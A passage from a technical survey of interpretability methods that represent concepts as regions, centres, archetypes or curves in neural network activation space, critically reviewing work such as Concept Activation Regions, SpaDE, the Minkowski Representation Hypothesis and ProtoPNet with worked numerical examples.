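Shafran and colleagues also tried adding the centroid to the activation instead of moving towards it. In a test on 100 regions in Gemma's later layer, the mean score fell from 0.24 to 0.124. They take this as evidence that a centroid represents an absolute position in activation space rather than a direction. The two operations are more alike than they seem, however, because

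(1 − *α*)*x* + *αμₖ* = (1 − *α*) [*x* + *α*/(1 − *α*) · *μₖ*]

Moving an activation halfway to the centroid gives the same vector as adding the whole centroid and halving the result. Both models rescale the activation before the next block uses it, which removes most of the halving's effect on that block. The activation's length still affects how much weight the later blocks' contributions carry, so the drop in score may come from the length of the steered activation or from the strengths tested.

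Both methods scored low in the same test. On a scale that runs to 2, the SAEs averaged 0.195, not far below MFA's 0.24. Two methods that use more information did better: ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, and prompting, which tells the model in words which concept to discuss.

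## Regions drawn from labelled examples

With labelled examples, a researcher first picks a concept, then collects inputs that show it (positives) and inputs that don't (negatives), and draws a region that separates the activations of the two sets. Clustering methods and mixtures instead find the regions first, and someone names them afterwards.

### Comparing two averages

The simplest supervised rule, nearest-mean classification, averages the positive and negative activations separately and assigns a new activation to the nearer average. As with any two centres, the assignment depends only on how far the activation lies along the direction from the negative average to the positive one. The rule can therefore be described equally well as a pair of regions or as a concept direction with a threshold. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, compared several ways of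 finding concept directions in the image classifier ResNet50. They found that this direction worked best with its threshold at the midpoint, and that it was surprisingly similar to the concept activation vector from a trained linear classifier.

The rule fails when the positives surround the negatives. Suppose the positives lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and the negative at (0, 0). Both averages are (0, 0), so every activation is equally close to both. A trained linear classifier can't separate them either, because any half-plane that contains both positives also contains the point between them. Giving each positive cluster its own centre would work, but the researcher would have to know there are two clusters.

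*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) argues that nothing in training discourages such arrangements, because training makes the last layer of a classifier separate its classes with flat boundaries, but not concepts that cut across classes. Its example is stripes, which tigers and zebras have and lions and cows lack. The network could place tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can then separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, and the average of each group is again (0, 0).

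With many dimensions and few examples, a linear classifier can usually separate its training data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 positive and 50 negative examples for each of 148 concepts, and a linear classifier separated every training set perfectly. It could do so for almost any labels in such a large space, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

### Comparing an activation with every example

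Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the assumption of a flat boundary with a weaker one, concept smoothness. Activation space must split into a region where the concept is mostly present and a region where it is mostly absent, and two activations that lie close together in a densely populated area must fall in the same region. They call the first region the concept activation region (CAR), and it may consist of several separate clusters.

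To locate the region, they compare a new activation with the labelled examples through a kernel, a function *κ* that is large for two nearby points and small for two distant ones. The concept density is the average kernel value over the positives *pᵢ* minus the average over the negatives *nᵢ*:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*N₊*) Σᵢ *κ*(*x*, *pᵢ*) − (1/*N₋*) Σᵢ *κ*(*x*, *nᵢ*)

The concept is present where the density is positive. For example, with the kernel exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between two points, and the activation (1.8, 0), the positive example at (2, 0) contributes exp(−0.04), or about 0.96, and the one at (−2, 0) contributes almost nothing. The negative example at (0, 0) contributes exp(−3.24), or about 0.04. The average over the two positive examples is 0.48, which exceeds 0.04, so the concept is present. The region has two separate pieces, one where the first coordinate is below −1.17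 and one where it is above 1.17, so it does not meet Gärdenfors's condition that natural categories are convex.

The result depends heavily on the width of the kernel. With exp(−(0.1*d*)²), which falls off ten times more slowly, the boundaries move out to about −7.1 and 7.1, so even the two positives are classified as lacking the concept. The rule depends on little more than the average and spread of each set when the kernel is very wide, and almost entirely on the closest example when it is very narrow.

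Computing the density takes one kernel value for every labelled example. To save time, Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the region with a support vector classifier, which assigns the concept when

Σᵢ *aᵢκ*(*x*, *pᵢ*) − Σᵢ *bᵢκ*(*x*, *nᵢ*) + *β* > 0

Training chooses the weights *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* and the constant *β* to make the margin between the two sets as wide as possible. Many weights usually end up at zero, so only the remaining examples, called support vectors, determine the border.

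The classifier and the density can give different labels. Fitting the classifier to the three points above gives each positive a weight of 0.68, the negative a weight of 1.37, and *β* a value of 0.34. The classifier still assigns the concept to (1.8, 0). It also assigns the concept to (0, 50), because every kernel value there is practically zero and only the positive *β* remains. The density there is minuscule but negative, so the density rule labels the concept absent. Like nearest-centre assignment, both rules label remote activations on almost no evidence.

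### Tests against concept activation vectors

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the regions on three networks, which classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECG), and photographs of 200 bird species (CUB). The digit concepts were four simple shapes, such as loops and vertical lines. The heartbeat concepts were four categories that cardiologists use to describe abnormal beats, and the bird concepts were 112 visual attributes, such as wing colour. They drew each region from 200 positive and 200 negative examples.

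On new examples, the regions were more accurate than linear classifiers, especially in later layers. In the penultimate layer of the bird network, an Inception-v3, the regions averaged 93% accuracy. The advantage was smaller in a ResNet-50 trained on the same bird data, where the regions reached 89% and the linear classifiers 87%, each with an uncertainty of one percentage point.

Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that linear classifiers perform poorly when a layer doesn't have many more dimensions than there are examples. That fits the digit network, whose penultimate layer has only five dimensions, but not the bird network, whose 2,048 dimensions are enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any 400 examples. The linear classifiers on the bird network must have generalised poorly to new photographs, which could depend on how they were trained as well as on the shape of the concepts.

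*Concept Activation Regions* also compares two scores for explaining whole classes. One, the TCAR score, is the share of a class's examples whose activations lie in the concept region. The other is the TCAV score, which ACE also uses to rank its clusters. The table gives each score's correlation with the share of the class's examples that humans labelled as showing the concept.

| Dataset | TCAR (regions) | TCAV (vectors) |
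|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates the share that the human labels record, while TCAV measures how the prediction responds to the concept. The two can differ for good reason, since every member of a species may have a grey back that the network ignores when it identifies the species. Some TCAV scores looked wrong, such as one linking American crows to yellow wings, but we can't determine from photograph labels whether the vector was inaccurate or the network really responds that way.

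The perfect correlation for MNIST is weaker evidence than it looks. The concept labels there follow from the digit, so every 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 counts as having a loop. A region that covers the activations of those five digits gets a perfect score whether or not the network represents loops.

The regions don't seem to depend much on the background. When Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the background of each bird photograph with a random scene, the correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.82.

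### Rotating and shifting the space

The kernel exp(−*d*²) depends only on distance. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that, with any such kernel, rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole activation space leaves their explanations unchanged. These transformations preserve every distance and therefore every kernel value. The density and the classifier's training depend on the activations only through kernel values, so neither changes.

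Nearest-mean classification has the same property, so the proof gives no reason to prefer regions to centres. The proof also doesn't cover maps that change distances. Rescaling a single coordinate can change the region, just as it can change which centre is nearest, even when the network's output stays the same. If the kernel's width is fixed, shrinking the whole space can also change the region. Dividing every coordinate in the example by ten has the same effect as using the wider kernel, which excluded both positives. A researcher can tie the width to the spread of the data, but this corrects only for uniform shrinking.

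The proof doesn't make regions comparable between separately trained networks either, because the distances between the same inputs differ and no rotation can correct that.

### Vectors from the border between two concepts

The border between two concepts can also provide a direction. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024), a December preprint, proposes a method for pairs of concepts such as the digits 0 and 2. For every activation of either concept, the method finds the closest activation of the other concept. It keeps the pairs in which each member is the closest to some activation of the other concept. It then subtracts one member of each pair from the other, scales the differences to length 1, and looks for the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to them.

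That vector points along the average of the scaled differences, so the method is close to taking the difference between two averages, but it uses only examples at the border. It has a similar weakness. If the positives lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and the negatives at (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0), the two differences point in opposite directions and cancel. Walker avoids such cases by comparing distinct concepts that a flat boundary can usually separate.

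Most of the evidence comes from a small network trained on MNIST, with each digit as a concept. For almost every pair of digits, a small step along the boundary vector raised the target digit's score more than a step along the concept activation vector did. This measure is proportional to the vector's length, so the comparison is fair only if the two vectors are equally long.

A different test avoids that problem by measuring how far an activation has to move before the network's answer changes. Turning a 0 into a 2 took a smaller move along the boundary vector, even for activations that were not at the border. This is better evidence that the boundary vector matches how the network separates those two digits.

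Walker also tested whether the vectors add up sensibly. The vector from 0 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 should resemble the vector from 0 to 3 more than it resembles the vector from 0 to any other digit. Boundary vectors passed this test more often than concept activation vectors. But simple differences between averages always add up exactly, since

(*m₂* − *m₀*) + (*m₃* − *m₂*) = *m₃* − *m₀*

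so passing the test doesn't show that a vector captures what relates the two digits.

The search for border pairs compares every activation in one set with every activation in the other, which becomes slow for large sets. Walker found fewer border pairs in the later layers of a vision transformer, so the vectors there depend on fewer examples.

### The choice of negatives

All of these methods need labelled examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that the accuracy of their regions for digits kept improving up to about 200 examples per set.

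Negatives are easier to collect than positives, because any input without the concept will do, but they shape the region just as much. If the positives stay at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and the negative moves from (0, 0) to (0, −3), the nearest-mean rule can now separate them, with its boundary at a height of −1.5. The point (0, 0), previously the negative example, now has the concept under both this rule and the density rule, although no positive has moved.

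One of Crabbé and van der Schaar's own experiments illustrates the danger. They tested whether a network trained on film reviews represents positive adjectives. Their positive examples were 90 sentences containing such adjectives, and their negative examples were 90 sentences from a collection of poems. The region classified 87% of new sentences correctly. A classifier could do well on this task by separating prose from poetry, unless the positive examples were also lines of verse.

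The results also depend on chance if the negatives are a random sample. Wenkmann and Garreau kept the positives the same, drew many random sets of negatives, and measured how much the results varied. With fixed positives and *N* random negatives, the variance of the difference between their average activations is proportional to 1/*N*, so using ten times as many negatives cuts the variance by a factor of ten. They proved that concept activation vectors and CARs follow the same rule under certain assumptions, and their experiments on images, text and tables roughly agreed.

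The scores were less predictable. TCAV depends on whether each example's sensitivity is positive or negative, and sensitivities near zero can change sign after a tiny change in the vector. In most settings, adding negatives therefore did little to steady the TCAV score. For one layer of a ResNet-50, the curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted imply a standard deviation of about 0.07 for TCAV with 10 negatives and 0.04 with 300, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for TCAR. In that layer, the region-based score was therefore less steady than the vector-based score with few negatives but slightly steadier with many. Regions also take longer to fit, since the time to fit a CAR grows with the square of the number of negatives.

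A stable region can still be wrong, because adding more negative examples from the same source only makes the region converge on the boundary that fits that source. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept pointed in quite different directions when learned from different datasets.

### Finding something other than the concept

A classifier can be accurate without having found the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect a concept such as "horse", then collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly labelled as horses. They trained a second classifier to separate these mistakes from other images without horses. This classifier could detect horses, although its training set contained none. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% for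 guessing.

The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the original accuracy comes from features that occur alongside the concept but are not part of it.

However, the way they selected the images explains part of this result. Every mistake lies on the positive side of the first classifier's boundary, so a classifier trained on the mistakes will tend to recover that boundary, whatever features it depends on. Some of the mistakes may also show things that look like the concept, as a cow looks like a horse. Their visualisations are more direct evidence. The images they generated to match the vector for "car" included road and vegetation as well as parts of cars. Adding pictures of empty roads to the negatives would be one way to discourage this.

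These experiments used only linear classifiers. A kernel classifier can draw many more boundaries, so it can more easily fit accidental patterns in a few hundred examples. When Crabbé and van der Schaar compared kernels on MNIST, the Matérn kernel classified every training example correctly but did worse than the Gaussian kernel on new examples. Testing on new examples can reveal this kind of error, but not a dependence on roads if the new photographs of cars also contain roads.

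A classifier can also find a concept that is present in the activations but not used by the network. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, then looked for the five grades that doctors use to describe how likely a tumour is to spread. The grades were not among the network's inputs, but a simple formula gives them from two scores that were. The concept classifiers identified the grades with 90% to 100% accuracy, and Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had discovered them. However, a classifier could compute the grade from activations that only passed on the two scores, even if the network never computed it.

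## Describing one activation by several centres

Nearest-centre assignment describes an activation by one centre, even if a second is almost as close. A Gaussian mixture divides the activation among all its clouds, but the shares, called responsibilities, are never exactly zero, so with thousands of clouds the full description is thousands of numbers long. A description would be easier to read if only a few centres had nonzero weights. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of assignment into a sparse autoencoder called SpaDE (sparsemax distance encoder).

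### Weights that can be exactly zero

In an SAE, an encoder computes the weight of each learned vector, or unit, and a decoder forms the weighted sum. In SpaDE, the encoder stores a centre *Wᵢ* for each unit and computes the weights from squared distances:

*z* = Sparsemax(−*λ*‖*x* − *Wᵢ*‖²)

Sparsemax takes a list of scores *yᵢ* and returns the weights

*zᵢ* = max(0, *yᵢ* − *τ*)

where the threshold *τ* is the number that makes the weights add up to 1.

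Suppose the squared distances from an activation to three centres are 1, 1.2 and 5. With *λ* = 1, the scores are −1, −1.2 and −5, the threshold is −1.6, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With *λ* = 10, the scores are −10, −12 and −50, the threshold is −11, and the weights are 1, 0 and 0, which is hard assignment. With *λ* = 0.1, the weights are about 0.47, 0.45 and 0.07, so all three centres get a share. For comparison, three equally common Gaussian clouds at these centres, each with a variance of one half, would have responsibilities of 54%, 45% and 1%.

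If only the two nearest centres have weight, the nearest one's weight is

*z*₁ = ½ + *λ*(*d*₂ − *d*₁)/2

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the squared distances. The two centres share the activation only while *d*₂ − *d*₁ is less than 1/*λ*. As in nearest-centre assignment, ‖*x*‖² cancels, so the weight changes linearly as the activation moves. For two centres a distance *L* apart, the shared zone is a flat strip of width 1/(*λL*) halfway between them. SpaDE's regions are therefore like Voronoi cells with blurred borders, and training adjusts *λ*, which sets the width of the blur. They also share a weakness of Voronoi cells. The weights always add up to 1, so an activation far from every centre still gets a full description.

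The decoder's vectors start equal to the centres but can move away from them during training. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty, Σᵢ *zᵢ*‖*x* − *Wᵢ*‖², which pulls each centre towards the activations assigned to it. If the assignment were hard and the decoder's vectors stayed equal to the centres, both terms would reduce to the squared distance that k-means minimises.

### The shape each encoder assumes

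SpaDE is one example in a more general argument by Hindupur and colleagues, who find that the region of activation space where a single SAE unit is active depends on the encoder. Most encoders first compute a linear score, *wᵢ·x* + *bᵢ*, for each unit. A ReLU encoder keeps positive scores and sets the rest to zero, a JumpReLU encoder keeps scores above a threshold, and a TopK encoder keeps the *k* highest.

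| Encoder | Where a unit is active | Concepts a unit can isolate | Active units per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from everything else | Varies |
| TopK | Where its score is among the *k* highest | Those that differ in angle | Fixed by *k* |
| SpaDE | Where its centre is among the nearest | Those that differ in distance | Varies |

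The regions of a TopK SAE without biases extend outward from the origin, like the cells of cosine assignment. If the SAE learns an offset, the regions extend outward from that point instead.

A unit can respond to only one concept if that concept's activations fit the shape of the unit's region. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that every encoder has a geometric assumption built in, and that changing the encoder can reveal some concepts and hide others. They note that some real concepts may not be separable by a flat boundary, for example if they differ mainly in the length of their activations. Concepts may also vary in dimension. Earlier work found a single direction for whether a statement is true, but a two-dimensional circle for the days of the week. ReLU and JumpReLU can adapt to varying dimension, but not to concepts that a flat boundary can't separate. TopK can handle such concepts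 to some extent, but its fixed *k* doesn't suit varying dimension.

The argument assumes that the aim is to have one unit per concept. A combination of units can identify a concept that none of them isolates, much as two coordinates identify a town on a map. A mismatch in shape therefore makes individual units harder to interpret, but the SAE may still represent the concept.

### From drawn clusters to photographs

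The first test used six round clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from it. The three outer clusters formed a triangle that enclosed the inner ones, so no straight line could separate an inner cluster from all the others. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 units on these points and scored each unit by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of points activating the unit that belong to the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster's points that activate the unit).

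SpaDE's best units scored 1.0 on both an outer and an inner cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units also scored 1.0 on the outer cluster, but at most 0.5 on the inner one, which is the score of a unit that covers the inner cluster and two others. A half-plane can cover an inner cluster and only one other, for a score of 0.67, so the half-plane shape accounts for most of the shortfall, but not all. TopK scored rather poorly on both clusters.

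TopK still had the lowest reconstruction error because two of its units served as axes for the whole plane. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data very well even when none of its units matches a cluster.

This test suits SpaDE, since round, well-separated clusters are the easiest case for any method based on distance. ReLU's difficulty also comes from crowding six clusters into two dimensions. In five dimensions, a flat boundary could separate each of six centres from the rest, unless the centres lined up in a special way. Whether real networks have the same problem depends on how far the number of concepts they represent exceeds their number of dimensions.

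The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had the same total variance but varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of units for each cluster, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs used more units for the clusters with more dimensions, and with one choice of settings SpaDE's number of active units matched the dimension almost exactly. ReLU and JumpReLU also did well, so the result is stronger evidence against a fixed *k* than for centres.

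For the third test, Hindupur and colleagues trained a small transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar with English word order, then trained SAEs on its middle activations. The concepts were parts of speech. SpaDE's best units identified them perfectly, while the ReLU and JumpReLU units scored lower. SpaDE used the settings that had worked on the drawn clusters, while the other SAEs' scores were the best from a range of settings, so the choice of settings did not favour SpaDE.

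The last test used DINOv2, a vision model that learned from unlabelled images, and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. SpaDE had the most specialised units for every class, with perfect scores for a few, including tench (a fish) and French horn. Some of its units also responded to hands, fins or the snouts of dogs. Hindupur and colleagues say the scores of ReLU and JumpReLU vary because some classes are more linearly separable than others. But the SAEs learned to reconstruct activations, not to separate classes, so a low score doesn't show that a flat boundary would fail to separate a class from the others. A linear classifier trained on the class labels would test this directly. The SAEs were also unusually small, with 200 units for activations of 768 numbers.

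In all four tests the concepts were mutually exclusive. For example, each word in the grammar has one part of speech, and each Imagenette photograph has one class. Hindupur and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with SpaDE's assumption that Euclidean distance separates concepts. They also warn that if too few units are active, SpaDE can learn special cases instead of general concepts. This may have happened in the first test, where grouping the points by their SpaDE weights split one of the six clusters in two.

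SpaDE has done worse on a large language model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, published in April 2026, reports that SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance in activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A mixture of factor analysers explained about 55%, and most of the SAEs that use directions explained between 84% and 89%. A token in ordinary text has many properties at once, and the tests with exclusive concepts did not cover this case.

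### Extreme points instead of averages

If a method describes activations as weighted averages of centres, the best centres may not be centroids. Suppose the activations are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10. K-means with two centres places them at 2.5 and 7.5, and weighted averages of those points cover only the middle half of the line. Archetypes are extreme points whose weighted averages reproduce the data, and here they are 0 and 10, which cover the whole line. K-means assigns an activation at 6 to the centroid at 7.5, whereas the archetypes describe it as a mix of 40% of the archetype at 0 and 60% of the one at 10.

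Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced archetypal analysis, the standard method for finding such points, in 1994. It minimises the reconstruction error under two conditions. The weights for each activation cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and each archetype must be a weighted average of actual activations. The second condition keeps the archetypes from moving outside the data.

A centroid represents what the activations in its cluster have in common, while an archetype represents an extreme that few activations come near. A researcher may therefore have hundreds of ordinary examples to use when naming a centroid, but only a handful for an archetype. A single odd activation can also become an archetype if it is far enough from the others. However, archetypes suit concepts that vary by degree, because the weights record where an activation lies between two extremes.

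The weights may not be unique. When four archetypes lie at the corners of a square, the point in the middle is the average of either pair of opposite corners. If the corners stand for different concepts, the two pairs give different explanations of the same activation, and both reproduce it exactly. SpaDE's weights are unique because sparsemax always has one solution, which here would give each corner a weight of one quarter.

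### Adding points from several regions

A single set of weights that add up to 1, as in a mixture of factor analysers, can't separate independent parts of an activation, such as a colour and a shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves that every centre is at least *δ* − *ε* away from every pure colour under three assumptions. Colour and shape contribute vectors at right angles to each other, every shape's vector has length at least *δ*, and every centre lies within *ε* of some possible sum of a colour and a shape. The result holds because a centre near such a sum contains some shape, which no choice of colour can cancel.

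No centre can then stand for red alone. But if two centres have the same shape and different colours, subtracting one from the other removes the shape and leaves the difference between the colours. Someone would first have to know which centres to pair.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (October 2025) proposes a structure that avoids the problem, called the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It divides the archetypes into groups, each with its own set of weights:

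*x* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ*

Here *aᵢⱼ* is archetype *j* in group *i*. Only a few groups are active for any one activation, and the weights within each active group are non-negative and add up to 1. The weighted averages of one group's archetypes fill a convex region, and the activation is the sum of one point from each active group's region. The set of all such sums is called the Minkowski sum of those regions. One group might represent kinds of animal, another colours and a third textures, so a patch of a photograph could be near "rabbit" in the first, "brown" in the second and "fluffy" in the third.

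For example, suppose a colour group has archetypes at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and a shape group has archetypes at (0, 2) and (0, −2). Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the colours give the point (1, 0), and weights of 1 and 0 on the shapes give (0, 2). The activation is the sum of these points, (1, 2). Changing the shape does not change the colour weights.

The main argument for the hypothesis comes from attention. A transformer layer has several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes a vector, called a value, for every token. Its output for a given token is a weighted average of those values, with positive weights that add up to 1, so it lies in the convex region that the values enclose. The layer multiplies each head's output by a matrix, which preserves weighted averages, and adds the results. The output of the attention step is therefore a sum of points from several convex regions, one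 per head.

The proof establishes only part of the hypothesis. Its regions differ between images because the values change with every image, but the hypothesis requires the same archetypes to recur across images. It also requires only a few groups to be active, and all the heads contribute to every output. Finally, a transformer layer adds the attention output to its existing activation and applies a nonlinear step, which may not preserve weighted averages.

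Any explanation based on closeness to archetypes is also ambiguous, because the activations do not determine the archetypes' positions. If two groups are always active together, adding a vector to every archetype in one group and subtracting it from every archetype in the other leaves all the activations unchanged. For example, a shift of (3, 0) moves the colour archetype from (2, 0) to (5, 0) and the shape archetype from (0, 2) to (−3, 2), but their sum is still (2, 2).

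### The evidence from DINOv2

The proposal grew out of an attempt to describe DINOv2 by directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports an SAE with 32,000 units that reconstructed the model's activations well, with eight active units per token on average. Many of the units' directions were similar, and some pairs were almost opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. If concepts were independent, as is usually assumed, the directions should be nearly at right angles to one another. Three units were active throughout the dataset and represented position in the image.

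Tokens from a single image also formed a smooth set that varied mainly along a few dimensions, even after the researchers removed the dimensions that encode position. DINOv2's training gives some reason to expect blends of reference points. The model learned by comparing whole images and hidden patches with two lists of about 128,000 learned vectors each, and its targets were soft assignments to those vectors.

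Two tests address the hypothesis more directly. The first compared two routes from one token's activation to another's. A straight line soon left the area where activations occur, while a path through a chain of neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* counts this as evidence for the hypothesis because small changes to the weights in different heads would produce such bent paths. But a path through actual tokens would stay close to the data whether or not the hypothesis were true. The straight-line result is, if anything, hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result is still compatible with the hypothesis if tokens occupy only part of the region or if different tokens use different groups.

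In the second test, archetypal analysis with ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens as well as an SAE did. This is impressive given how tightly the method restricts the archetypes. However, the ten archetypes described only 261 tokens, which already varied along few dimensions, so other methods with about nine dimensions might do equally well. Archetypal analysis also has just one group, so the test doesn't check whether several groups add together, which is what distinguishes the Minkowski hypothesis from simpler ones.

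*Into the Rabbit Hull* calls these results "compatible evidence, not proof", because other mechanisms could produce the same patterns. It remains a conjecture that DINOv2 has stable groups of archetypes, that they correspond to categories such as animals and textures, and that the model relies on them. If they exist, researchers should steer the model by moving an activation towards an archetype and stopping when it gets there, as Shafran and colleagues do with centroids.

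### Concepts that lie along a curve

Some concepts have a natural order that neither a single direction nor centre can represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines several such concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt varies only in the day of the week, the activations form a circle. Years form a helix, and colours form a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around the bowl. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface of this kind.

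An activation's position on the curve affects what the model predicts. The researchers computed centroids for successive values of a concept and moved an activation from one centroid to the next in small steps. The model's predictions shifted smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because small changes to an activation usually produce small changes in output. It is more informative that the predictions followed the order of the concept's values.

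An SAE can represent such a curve in two ways. In the first, called capture, a small group of units is active everywhere on the curve, and their weights act as coordinates. Two directions are enough for a circle, with an offset that keeps both weights positive. In the second, called tiling, each unit is active on only part of the curve. In the paper's terms, tiling is shattering if the parts hardly overlap, so that one unit replaces another as the activation moves along the curve, and dilution if many redundant units overlap at each point. A shattered curve is close to a set of nearest-centre regions, even though the SAE's units are formally directions.

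In experiments on artificial data, each data point was the sum of points on four shapes, drawn from a collection of 48 that included circles, spheres and spirals. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best when about four units were active. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared units, and when many more were active, the representation became diluted.

In Llama, the SAEs did not capture the curves compactly. For each concept, the researchers added the most useful units one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the curve. The reconstruction kept improving long after the group had as many units as the curve had dimensions. Among the units for years, some were active once every ten years and tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade. Someone who inspected only one of these units might see a detector for years ending in 7 and miss the helix it belongs to.

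The days of the week also provided a check on Hindupur and colleagues' argument. Different units responded to different days, and the boundaries between days depended on the encoder. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while the standard ReLU SAE used flat boundaries. The model and its activations were the same in each case, so differences in the boundary between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" came from the choice of SAE.

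Enough centres can also represent a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* requires every centre to lie close to the curve and every point of the curve to have a centre nearby. Linking nearby centres then recovers the curve's overall shape. Seven centres for the days of the week, each linked to its two neighbours, would form a ring. These links restore the order that a plain list of nearest centres leaves out. The method works only if the concept appears on its own, or if other properties stay fixed.

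With an SAE, someone must first identify which units belong to the same curve. The researchers compared five measures of how closely two units are related, using three units each for colours, days and temperature. The similarity of the units' directions did not reveal the groups. Two other measures did: how often one unit was active when the other was, and a statistical model that estimates whether two units tend to activate together or exclude each other, given the activity of the other units. The test covered only nine units, but the statistical model also found groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole SAE without labels. It also found an unexpected group that tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

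## Prototypes trained as part of the network

Most of the methods described so far explain a network after it has been trained. A network with built-in prototypes computes its predictions from the distances between its representations and the prototypes, so an explanation that lists those distances gives numbers the network used. This only partly ensures that the explanation is faithful, because a prototype may not stand for the concept a person sees in it.

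### Classifying by distance

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built an early network of this kind. An encoder compresses each image into a short vector *z*. A prototype layer then computes the squared distance from *z* to every prototype *pⱼ*, and the score for class *k* is a weighted sum of those distances:

*vₖ* = Σⱼ *wₖⱼ* ‖*z* − *pⱼ*‖²

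The network predicts the class with the highest score. A decoder turns vectors back into images, so a researcher can see what a prototype looks like.

If each class has one prototype, whose distance has weight −1 for that class and 0 for the others, the network picks the class of the nearest prototype, and its decision regions are Voronoi cells. Li and colleagues instead learn the weights during training, so every distance can affect every class. The total weight on ‖*z*‖² then usually differs between classes, so the term no longer cancels when two classes are compared, and the boundaries are curved.

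Training reduces the classification error, the decoder's reconstruction error and two further terms:

*R₁* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖*pⱼ* − *zᵢ*‖²

*R₂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*zᵢ* − *pⱼ*‖²

Here *m* is the number of prototypes, *n* is the number of training images, and *zᵢ* is the encoded version of image *i*. *R₁* pulls each prototype towards an encoded training image, and *R₂* pulls each encoded training image towards a prototype. *R₂* is the k-means total divided by *n*, but here training moves the encoded images as well as the centres.

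Li and colleagues removed these terms in an experiment with computer-generated cars seen from 11 angles. Without *R₁*, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without *R₂*, some prototypes resembled one another, and the set did not cover the full range of cars.

The prototypes barely reduced accuracy on these simple tasks. With 15 prototypes for handwritten digits, the network classified 99.22% of 10,000 test images correctly, two images fewer than a version with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes. For cars, the prototype network scored 93.5% and the ordinary version 94.2%, a difference of one image out of 154.

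The learned weights show that the network works largely by elimination. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0, so every unit of squared distance from it lowers that class's score by 25.66. An image of a 6 is far from this prototype, so its score for the class 0 falls a lot, while the same score for an image of a 0 falls only a little. "It looks like this 0" therefore correctly describes the distances, but the prediction depends mostly on the large distances to the other digits' prototypes, which lower the scores of those digits.

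A prototype's picture can also give the wrong idea of its role. One prototype looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for 2, −4.14 for 8 and −4.82 for 7, so a greater distance from it lowers the score for 7 more than the score for 2.

### How ProtoPNet reaches a prediction

The next step was to compare parts of images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which has no decoder, because the earlier network's decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. Their main test used photographs of 200 bird species, cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in five steps:

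1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patch activations, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. The prototype layer, which holds ten prototypes per species, computes the squared distance *d*² from each of the 2,000 prototypes to each of the 49 patches.
3. The layer converts every distance into a similarity score, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *ε*)), where *ε* is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.
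4. For each prototype, only the highest of the 49 scores counts. It measures how strongly the prototype's part appears anywhere in the photograph.
5. The last layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

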